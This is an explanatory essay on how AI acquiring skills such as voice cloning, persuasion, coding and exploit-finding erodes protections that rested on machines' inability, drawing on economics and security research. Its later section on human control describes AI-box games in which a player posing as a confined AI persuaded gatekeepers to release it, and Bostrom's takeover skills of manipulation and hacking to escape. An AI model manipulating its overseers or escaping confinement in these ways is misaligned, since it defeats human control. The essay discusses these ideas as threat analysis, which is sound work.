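# Skills once thought to protect people from machines, and what happened when machines acquired them

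## How the lack of a skill can protect people

Some harms are rare because the people who want to cause them do not know how and have no tool that can do it for them. Since the early days of computing, people have applied this reasoning to machines. Because machines could not hold a persuasive conversation, guess what someone else was thinking, write a program or prove a new theorem, people concluded that salespeople and programmers would keep their work, that a fraudster would have to spend hours on each victim, and that humans would stay in charge of whatever they built. Machines have since acquired many of these skills, some slowly and some within months, making them available to everyone, including people who meant harm. Economists, computer-security engineers and researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have all had to deal with the result.

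### Threat models and barriers

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what stands in the way. The term comes from computer security, where OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, run by a software security foundation, uses it for a structured picture of everything that affects an application's safety. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by practitioners, reduces the exercise to four questions: what the thing is, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the job was good enough. Most people already do this without using the name. A university course text, *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), gives the example of a traveller who lives 150 miles from the airport and thinks ahead about traffic, flat tyres and security queues.

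In a threat model, an attacker's lack of skill is one of the barriers to an attack, though people often don't write it down. A householder who lists the front-door lock as a defence is also counting on most passers-by being unable to pick it.

A barrier by inability is protection that exists because no available machine can do a certain thing. Telephone banking had one in voice authentication. When Barclays introduced it, the bank's head of personal banking called each person's voice "as unique as a fingerprint", according to ITPro's *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking*. The Irish bank AIB told customers much the same in *What is Voice ID?*, adding that its system recognised over 100 features of a voice. These claims about voices were not wrong, but the check protected accounts only as long as no machine could copy a voice well enough to pass it. In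 July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience of regulators and bankers that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move large sums, and that AI had "fully defeated" it, as Fortune (2025) reported. People turned out to be no better at checking voices. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees in under an hour to a caller who had the voice of an acquaintance but was someone else.

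A barrier by scarcity protects people because few have a skill, or because using it takes many hours of human work. Forging banknotes used to require a trained printer with an offset press. In 1995 digital equipment accounted for less than 1 percent of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States, according to the National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006). Then scanners and inkjet printers reached ordinary homes. The share of suppressed counterfeiting operations that used digital methods rose from under 20 percent in 1995 to 93 percent in fiscal 2001, according to the National Academies' *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007). Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reports that more than half of the $88 million in fake currency the government recovered in a year was made on ordinary inkjet or laser printers. One woman scrubbed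 the ink off $5 bills with a toothbrush, dried them with a hairdryer and reprinted them as fifties and hundreds.

The amount of work an attack requires can protect people even when the attack takes little skill. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing a customer's dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

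Friction makes an attack slow or tedious, while a hard barrier stops it however long the attacker keeps trying. A bicycle lock with three number dials is friction, because a thief who tries one combination every two seconds can get through all 1,000 in about 33 minutes. A phone that erases itself after ten wrong guesses at a six-digit code is much closer to a hard barrier, because the thief gets only ten tries at a million possible codes.

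The distinction between tedious and hard barriers matters for machines because they do not get bored. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a new model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, they wrote that software defences that make a break-in "tedious, rather than impossible" may weaken considerably, since a model run at scale gets through the tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to keep their value, but their own examples make the distinction less clear. One technique they count as a hard barrier places the core of the operating system at a random location in memory. The model got past it on several occasions by first finding a second flaw that revealed the location, so the strength of the barrier depends on whether the attacker has such a flaw.

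### One missing skill, three conclusions

The claim that machines cannot persuade reassures people with different worries. To someone worried about employment, it means that sales and fundraising jobs are safe. To someone worried about crime, it means that large-scale fraud by conversation is unlikely, because each victim takes up a human's time. To someone worried about powerful AI, it means that people will stay in charge, because a machine could not talk its operators into doing something unwise.

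Each of these conclusions needs a different further assumption. Whether the job survives depends on what customers want and what employers will pay for. A shop can replace a persuasive salesperson with a page that only compares prices, so the job may disappear even though no machine can match the salesperson's skill. The job may also survive long after a machine has the skill, if customers prefer dealing with a person or the law requires one.

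An employer wants a salesperson who does well on an ordinary day, but a fraudster can fail nearly every time and still profit, so a machine that persuades poorly by professional standards could still be useful for crime. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of possible misuses of AI, noted that generic phishing (fake messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) is profitable despite very low success rates, purely because of its scale. But the fraudster also has to get the money out. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need go-betweens to turn stolen access into cash, and the supply of go-betweens limits the business. That limit doesn't depend on persuasion, so it could remain even after machines learn to persuade well.

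A system might need to persuade only one well-placed person for people to lose control of it, so its average success at persuasion is a bad guide to the risk. It also has less need to persuade its operators if they have already given it access to their accounts and machinery. Without that access, even a very persuasive system may fail to gain control if the people it talks to cannot authorise anything alone.

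So the three conclusions can fail in any order, and evidence about one is little help in judging the others. For example, full employment among salespeople is not evidence that fraud has stayed the same.

### Counting attempts

The conclusion about attacks has a simple arithmetic behind it:

attempts at harm = motivated people × share who have the skill × attempts each can afford

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people want to cause a particular harm, 1 in 1,000 of them has the skill, and each skilled person can make one attempt. There would be 10 attempts. If anyone could rent the skill cheaply from a machine, there might be 10,000 attempts, even though the number of people who want to cause the harm has not changed.

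| Invented case | Motivated people | Share with the skill | Attempts each | Attempts at harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill is scarce | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| One in ten rents it | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Everyone rents it | 10,000 | all | 1 | 10,000 |
| Everyone rents it, and attempts become cheap | 10,000 | all | 20 | 200,000 |

The formula is a product, so if any factor is zero, the result is zero. In this model, a barrier by inability makes the share zero when people lack the skill too, and nobody has to find out how many motivated people there are or what they could afford. Once the share rises above zero, the result depends on those neglected numbers, and there may be no good estimates of them.

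In computer security, people can now in effect rent a skill they lack. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a piece of software overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. Anthropic restricted access to that model, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published results with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use.

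The last factor, what each attacker can afford, has the best-developed theory. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, started from a puzzle. The traditional threat model has one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who tries everything until something works, so Alice must block every possible attack. Yet most of the internet's two billion users ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm. Herley's answer was that there are nowhere near two billion Mallorys. Even two million attackers would leave users ahead by a thousand to one. And an attacker who wants money must earn more on average than he spends, counting the failures and the cost of finding the right victims:

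average gain − cost > 0

Herley then separated attacks by how their cost grows. Doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, but doubles the cost of a non-scalable one. Non-scalable attacks include anything that takes effort for each victim, such as researching a person's school and pets or writing a message that only that person would believe. Finding victims is also expensive. If 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off, he must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among the good targets as among everyone else. Under these conditions, technically sound attacks become "impossible to run profitably".

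This barrier depends on human attention being scarce and expensive. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would remove it. Human attackers look for one difficult flaw in a product with millions of users, because only that repays the labour. A model can look for thousands of easy flaws in products with a few thousand users each, and tailor the attack to each person. Some of the attacks the team demonstrated were still too expensive to run widely in 2025, but the team expected models to get cheaper. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how the attacker then becomes a manager who names the targets and objectives and leaves the work to the machine. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that with fully autonomous operation, the volume of attacks may depend more on what the AI can do than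 on how many attackers there are.

Newcomers who rely on a machine's skill will probably fail often. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for this in its estimates for the most demanding kinds of intrusion, predicting that most of the newly enabled attempts will fail. In the same invented example, the 10 original experts cause 5 harms if they succeed half the time. The 9,990 newcomers add about 100 more if they succeed 1 time in 100, and even a success rate of 1 in 2,000 would be enough to double the experts' damage. The newcomers' incompetence reduces the harm, but it would have to be extreme to offset a thousandfold rise in the number of people making attempts.

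Published models add further factors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right given how widely the experts differed on the number of attackers and attempts.

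The simple formula also treats its factors as independent, but they are not. People who trained for years in a skill may be more or less inclined to misuse it than people who learned it recently. In Righetti's (2025) model of biological attacks by individuals, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, AI help increases the number of capable people about elevenfold but the yearly risk only about sevenfold, partly because he assumes that rates of intent differ between groups. The number of difficult steps also affects who is likely to attack. According to *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, an attack that requires many difficult steps is more likely to come from a powerful actor than a weak one, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

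### The defender can rent the skill too

The example so far unrealistically assumes that the defender does nothing. A tool that finds a flaw for a burglar will also find it for the householder. In the invented example, 10 attempts at even odds caused 5 harms. If 10,000 people now try, and the defender uses the same rented skill to cut the overall success rate to 1 in 2,000, there are still 5 harms. At 1 in 100, there are 100. If the 10,000 attempts are spread over a year, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means one harm every ten years, and the public is far safer than before the skill could be rented. We can't tell from the number of attempts alone which of these will happen.

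Security experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, and they cite the fuzzer, a program that feeds millions of random inputs to software until something breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers at first but are now a standard tool for securing software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more pessimistic, arguing that attackers have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automating their work. The Anthropic team's own figures support the pessimistic view in the short run. When they published, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. Part of the delay came from Anthropic having people check the serious reports before sending them on, but this also shows that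 finding flaws had become fast while checking and repairing them was still limited by how quickly people could work.

Banknotes are a more comforting case. Years after home printers had made forgery easy, the National Academies still described the counterfeiting rate of US currency as low. A forger must print a note and then get it past a cashier, and defenders can make either step harder. They can also stop relying on a barrier that no longer works, which is all Altman was asking the banks to do.

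### Three meanings of "impossible"

People who say that a machine cannot do something may mean any of three claims, and they often slide between them.

The strongest reason to think machines will never acquire a skill is that it is impossible in principle. No machine will ever write down a fraction exactly equal to the square root of two, because a proof rules it out. Such claims last, but they need the support of a proof or a law of nature, and for most human skills nobody has offered one that stood up. In 2018, for example, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* found "no obvious reason" why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from a real recording.

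A weaker claim is that something is impossible with present methods. The banks that used voiceprints could justifiably claim only this much. Herley's claim that some attacks are unprofitable is of the same kind, but it depends on present prices as well as present methods. Such claims can be entirely correct when made, but we can't tell from them how long they will hold, since a new method may arrive next year or never.

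"Not soon" is a forecast that concedes machines could acquire a skill later, usually without giving a date. The 2018 survey predicted that AI tools would ultimately outperform humans at hacking, "though perhaps not for some time". Eight years later, Carlini and colleagues reported that a model had written attacks in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Writing attacks is only one part of hacking, and "some time" could mean eight years. But a company that read the phrase in 2018 and built a system meant to last ten years would have planned for human attackers when it also needed to plan for AI.

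## 1950 to 2013: the skills expected to keep jobs human

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. Few people had seen a computer at the time, but many had told Alan Turing what machines would never do, and he listed some of their claims. They said a machine would never be kind or friendly, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, use words properly, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, make someone fall in love with it or do something really new.

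People rarely offered any support for these claims, so Turing guessed at where they came from. He thought people had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing thought that many of the limits people saw in machines came from small storage capacity. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare.

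Turing's reply showed that the claims lacked support, not that they were false, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments of his own. His list also mixes feelings with effects on other people. Whether a machine can enjoy strawberries depends on what goes on inside it, but whether it can make someone fall in love with it depends only on what it does. A victim of romance fraud loses the same money whether or not the machine feels anything.

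### Rules that nobody can state

One argument for human advantage that did have support was that people can do many things without being able to explain how, and a programmer cannot write instructions that nobody knows. Turing discussed an early version. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation, not even for traffic lights, because a fault might show red and green together. But he denied that this made people different in kind from machines, since the behaviour of either may follow laws that nobody has discovered. As an example, he described a small program he had put on the computer at Manchester that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from the earlier ones.

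The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people respond to a whole situation and that no list of facts and rules captures what they know. Michael Polanyi had already summed up the idea as "We can know more than we can tell". His term "tacit knowledge" is the usual name for practical know-how that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey.

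Tacit knowledge also helps explain why early forecasts about jobs went wrong. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum warning that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. Levy and Murnane (2004) point out in *The New Division of Labor* that computers could already play a good game of chess, so it was easy to assume they would soon manage what a four-year-old can do, such as crossing a crowded room to pick an apple from a bowl. Forty years later no machine could reliably fetch the apple. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

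In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane turned the argument about unstated rules into a theory of work. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them as code. Bookkeeping counts as routine and truck driving as non-routine, so the division has little to do with prestige. They also classed persuading, selling, medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing people as non-routine. For these tasks they predicted "strong complementarities", meaning that computers would make workers more productive without replacing them.

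Their model of the economy fits on one line:

output = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is human labour on routine tasks, C is computing power measured in the same units, N is human labour on non-routine tasks, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers appear only in the first bracket, where they can stand in for routine workers unit for unit. The value of one more unit of non-routine work is then

β × ((R + C) / N)^(1−β)

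so it rises as computing gets cheaper and firms buy more of it. Take invented numbers, with β at one half and both R + C and N at 100. An extra unit of selling adds 0.5 to output. If firms buy computers until R + C reaches 400, the same unit adds 1. The salesperson has become twice as valuable without learning anything.

The theory fit the recent past well. Autor and his co-authors used official descriptions of occupations to rank American jobs by their content from 1960 to 1998. The average job's rank for non-routine interactive work rose from the 50th percentile of the 1960 distribution to the 62nd, while its rank for routine mental work fell to the 44th. The shifts were larger in industries that adopted computers quickly. They estimated that changes in tasks could account for 60 percent of the relative growth in demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

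But the prediction about salespeople holds only as long as computers cannot do the tasks in the last term of the equation. Autor and colleagues presented this inability as a limit of computers at the time. They wrote that non-routine mental tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers and that very few programs could "form persuasive arguments". In a footnote, they mentioned neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, as a technology under development that had so far mattered little.

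Levy and Murnane made the bolder prediction that two skills would keep gaining value: expert thinking, or solving new problems that have no routine solution, and complex communication, or persuading, explaining and otherwise conveying a particular interpretation of information. They wrote that the boundary between human and computer work would shift, but always in a direction that made these skills more important, and they wanted schools to teach them.

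*How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005), a paper adapted from the book, explained why selling is especially hard to reduce to rules. When a salesperson tells a customer that he looks perfect in lime green trousers, he cannot tell from the words alone whether she means it. So she reads his body language, corrects misunderstandings quickly and smiles at the right moments to create a context in which he believes her. Software can sometimes avoid this problem by fixing the context in advance. The switchboard program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked callers only for a first and last name, because it could not have handled someone who rambled about a physics professor called Smith. A salesperson cannot ask customers to limit their speech in this way. The skills Levy and Murnane described would work equally well for a confidence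 trickster, because they help the speaker to be believed whether or not she is telling the truth.

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane knew that computers could learn some rules from examples. Mortgage lenders already used an equation, fitted to old loans, that estimated the chance of default from fourteen items on an application. But Levy and Murnane did not expect such methods to reach very far. They put writing a legal brief and turning left across traffic among the tasks for which people could not, at least for the moment, find rules of any kind. In their 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, they wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate a driver making that turn.

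In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Engineers had collected large amounts of data on roads and drivers and let computers work out much of what to do, without anyone writing out the rules for a left turn. The economists had been right that people could not state such rules, which is still true, but wrong to assume that a machine needed someone to state them. Turing had questioned that assumption half a century earlier.

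### Forty-seven percent

After the driverless car, people needed a new way to predict which jobs were safe from automation. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, proposed the best-known one in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They argued that computers could already, in principle, take over almost any task for which enough data existed, apart from three kinds they called engineering bottlenecks. They expected these to remain beyond computers for the next decade or two. In their view, computers would soon take over truck driving and legal writing, but not persuasion.

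Frey and Osborne gave a reason for each bottleneck. Perception and manipulation were hard because homes and building sites are cluttered, objects come in irregular shapes, and a robot that drops something has to notice and recover. Creative intelligence was hard because it was difficult to specify in a program what makes a new thing valuable. Producing novelty was easier, and a drawing program called AARON had already made thousands of pictures for galleries. In social intelligence, computers struggled to recognise natural emotion as it happened and struggled more to respond to it. Even in plain text, programs had failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test, that they were human. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the common-sense knowledge that people share and find hard to articulate.

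They measured the bottlenecks with nine ratings from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that scores how much of each ability an occupation requires. The scale for manual dexterity, for example, runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges quickly, to performing open-heart surgery. The table gives the average ratings for jobs classified as low and high risk.

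| Bottleneck | O\*NET rating | Low-risk jobs | High-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
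| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 34 |

The jobs at high risk needed more dexterity on average than the safe ones, but less creative and social skill. The estimate therefore depended heavily on creative and social skills remaining hard to automate.

The ratings say nothing directly about automation, so Frey and Osborne needed examples. With a group of machine-learning researchers they went through job descriptions and labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing those they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It gives each occupation a hidden score f and converts the score into a probability:

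P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −3 gives 0.047, the figure for mathematicians. They found f using a Gaussian process, a method that gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings and falls back towards one half for an occupation unlike any of the examples. Unlike a simple weighted sum, it allows one rating to matter only when another is high or low.

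Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled jobs and tested it on the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. On a measure where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a weighted sum. This high score means only that the nine ratings predicted the researchers' own labels well. Nobody could yet check whether those labels would prove correct, and if the researchers had misjudged persuasion, the classifier would have repeated their mistake in hundreds of other occupations.

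Frey and Osborne treated their labels as fallible, and some of the classifier's final probabilities disagreed with them. The classifier gave waiters, whom they had labelled not automatable, a 0.94 probability of automation, and gave surveyors, whom they had labelled automatable, a probability of 0.38.

Frey and Osborne applied the method to 702 occupations covering 138 million American jobs. It put 47 percent of employment in the high-risk group, with a probability of automation above 0.7, another 19 percent in the middle group, and 33 percent below 0.3. The 47 percent is an estimate of how much employment was in occupations that machines could potentially take over "perhaps a decade or two" later, not a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would actually be lost, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

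| Occupation | Estimated probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 |
| Software developers, systems software | 0.13 |
| Travel agents | 0.099 |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 |
| Sales engineers | 0.0041 |

Frey and Osborne's classifier gave programmers' jobs near even odds of automation and placed application developers among the safest workers in the country, with a probability of 0.042. Yet their text warned that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", because algorithms might learn to write programs from large collections of code. The classifier could not account for that possibility because none of its nine ratings measures anything specific to programming. Language models now write much of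 the code that developers used to write, so the warning has held up better than the estimate for application developers.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) counted persuasion among the skills that would hold back automation, yet it ranked telemarketers as the most exposed of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne explained that some sales jobs involve talking to people without requiring much social intelligence. That is reasonable as labour economics, but it meant that the general claim that machines would not soon persuade people was no reassurance about fraud. Fraudsters can fail with nearly everyone and still profit, so they need a telemarketer's level of skill at most.

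### The safe havens, ten years later

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the following year Frey and Osborne revisited their work in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They gave up part of their 2013 position, when they had firmly believed that creative, social and unstructured manual work would remain "safe havens" for people in the absence of major leaps.

They no longer claimed that social skill would protect work done at a distance. They wrote that, as a general rule, AI can potentially do any task that people can do remotely. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. They expected many jobs without face-to-face contact to disappear, and named telemarketers, call-centre operators and travel agents. Ten years earlier, they had given travel agents a 0.099 probability of being automated.

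They also stopped considering creative work that recombines existing ideas safe from automation. Their example was a ChatGPT script in which the comedian Jerry Seinfeld struggles to learn a sorting algorithm. The script followed the form of his show and included a passable joke, but the audience also laughed for no reason when someone ordered a chicken salad. They thought AI might write another Batman plot, but not *The Seventh Seal*. A programmer cannot specify the target of a real breakthrough in advance, and they doubted that any prompt would have led a machine to Marcel Duchamp's urinal.

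They still expected three kinds of work to stay with people. The first was work done in person, because language models have no bodies and people who can persuade a group face to face would be worth more once everyone's letters came from the same software. The second was work that depends on long relationships. Amazon gave large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI for contracts too small to justify a person's time. The third was physical work in unstructured places, where they expected machines to struggle, especially if a mistake could kill someone.

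Frey and Osborne then made a new guess, that current language models might not be far from the upper limit of what they could do. The models had already consumed so much of the internet that training data could hardly grow by further orders of magnitude, and poor machine-written text might fill the web and spoil it as training material. Many people expected the steady improvement of computer chips to stall by about 2025. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had cost more than $100 million to train, and nobody had proved that the business would be profitable. In October they repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (Frey and Osborne, 2023), adding the cost of energy as a further obstacle. In both pieces they also argued that models trained on average writing would produce average work.

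By December 2026, Frey and Osborne's guess that models would converge on average human ability looked badly wrong. Models had proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Developers had got around part of the data shortage by training models through trial and error on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Money wasn't an obstacle either, as the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Frey and Osborne were right that models would go on making things up, and they had limited their forecast to "the absence of major breakthroughs". Perhaps the new training methods count as a breakthrough, in which case the forecast wasn't wrong, but it was of little use to anyone who needed to know whether one was coming.

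Their concession that machines could do remote social work has held up well, and they could have gone further, since models can now out-argue practised human persuaders in text. The range of creative work that only people can do has shrunk more than they expected. Mathematics was the most vulnerable part because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check it. Their question about what a machine should aim for therefore has an answer in mathematics, though it is harder to answer for conceptual art.

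Machines have had mixed success with physical work. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic, including left turns, in San Francisco and several other American cities, so high stakes alone did not prevent automation. Cluttered homes still seem harder for robots than streets.

In-person work and long relationships have probably protected jobs best, partly because they never depended only on skill. A patient may want a doctor in the room however well a machine explains the treatment. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1960 that a larger share of people would work face to face with others, and Levy and Murnane judged him largely right. But a preference for human company protects a job only where the customer can insist on it. A fraudster chooses how to contact a victim and can telephone, as the caller in Kolkata did.

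## 2002 to 2023: missing skills in the argument over human control

While economists asked which skills would keep people employed, a smaller group of writers asked whether people could stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves. A common answer was that nobody had to give a dangerous machine any power, because its makers could keep it on an isolated computer and only let it answer questions.

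In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, tested this answer on two people who were confident they would never release such a machine. Yudkowsky played the machine by typing, and each of them played a gatekeeper who had to keep talking for at least two hours. The rules forbade real bribes. Both gatekeepers let him out. He never published the conversations, and when he later played three more games for higher stakes, he won one and lost two. Five games are weak evidence, and no program of 2002 could have held such a conversation. But if a person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper who expects to resist, then isolating a machine on a computer protects people partly because the machine lacks the skill to persuade them to release it.

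### Bostrom's list

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, included persuasion among six skills an AI would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The six were improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. With social manipulation, a confined AI could talk its gatekeepers into releasing it or recruit human supporters. With hacking, it could escape without anyone's consent and steal money or computing power. Bostrom thought an AI that lacked some of these skills might acquire them if it was good enough at improving itself.

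He did not claim that any machine in 2014 had such skills or would soon have them. Much of the later criticism was about whether machines had these skills or were close to acquiring them.

### Pinker: no motive, no skill, no helpers

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, considered fears of computers running amok a waste of emotional energy. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", and that slow progress would leave engineers plenty of time to add safeguards. He also argued that intelligence is separate from motive, so a designed machine need not have the urge to dominate that evolution gave some primates. This argument could be right however capable machines become, but it does not address the danger of a person who has that urge and uses the machine as a tool.

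Pinker's argument in that case was that few people could carry out such a plan. An evil genius would need both a thirst for mass murder and brilliance in technology. He would have to recruit a competent team that kept his secret, and the plan would have to survive detection, betrayal and bad luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million has the wish, 1 in 1,000 of those has the talent, 1 in 10 of those can assemble the team, and 1 in 10 of those escapes detection. Among eight billion people, that gives 0.08 of a person, so probably nobody. If a machine supplies the talent and does the team's work, the result is 800 people. A smaller team also has fewer members who might betray the plan, so more than 1 in 10 might escape detection.

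Pinker returned to the subject in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In an extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he called each AI system an "idiot savant" that could barely handle problems outside its training. He cited a program that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. He knew of no project to build a general AI, although DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly pursuing one. He argued that even a general AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because it would need factories, energy and materials.

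In the same extract, Pinker reassured readers about jobs by pointing to a different skill. He wrote that driving a car was an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher or changing a nappy, so people would have plenty of work until robots could do such things. The clumsiness that this argument relied on has lasted fairly well, unlike the poor reasoning that he partly relied on in his argument about human control.

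Pinker gave his most exact account of that weakness a year later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He wrote that AI worked only where training data was enormous, success could be measured immediately and precisely, the environment stayed the same, and the problem needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2019. Models have since proved theorems that required plenty of stepwise and abstract reasoning, although these theorems fit his point about measuring success.

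Pinker has kept to his conclusion. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that AI has real dangers but still called most doom scenarios preposterous. Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticised a forecast in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of that forecast, replied that Pinker had doubted further progress at each stage since 2019. In 2023, for instance, Pinker noted that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) conceded that progress will level off eventually but saw no good reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability.

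Pinker's claim about the brain in a vat depends on whether people cooperate with machines, not on how well machines reason. Social manipulation was on Bostrom's list because it is a way to get that cooperation. People have also cooperated without being persuaded, by connecting AI systems to their email and bank accounts for convenience.

### Etzioni: a survey and four canaries

*What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, complaining that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". In September 2016 he answered Bostrom with a survey that asked leading AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent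 chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had never asked whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They pointed out that nobody ignores climate change just because the worst of it is decades away.

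The respondents have been right so far, since ten years passed without a machine that outperforms the best people at practically everything. But a machine can take over the work of a fraudster or hacker long before it reaches that standard, and the survey did not cover that possibility.

In 2020 Etzioni named the missing skills. His essay *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* proposed four "canaries", after the birds whose collapse warned miners of gas:

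- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a learner driver does when she decides to practise parallel parking
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues
- an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer. He found it hard to believe that AI was about to take over the world if it could not work out what "it" meant. He thought machines were decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old. Once warning signs of more capable AI appeared, he expected there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

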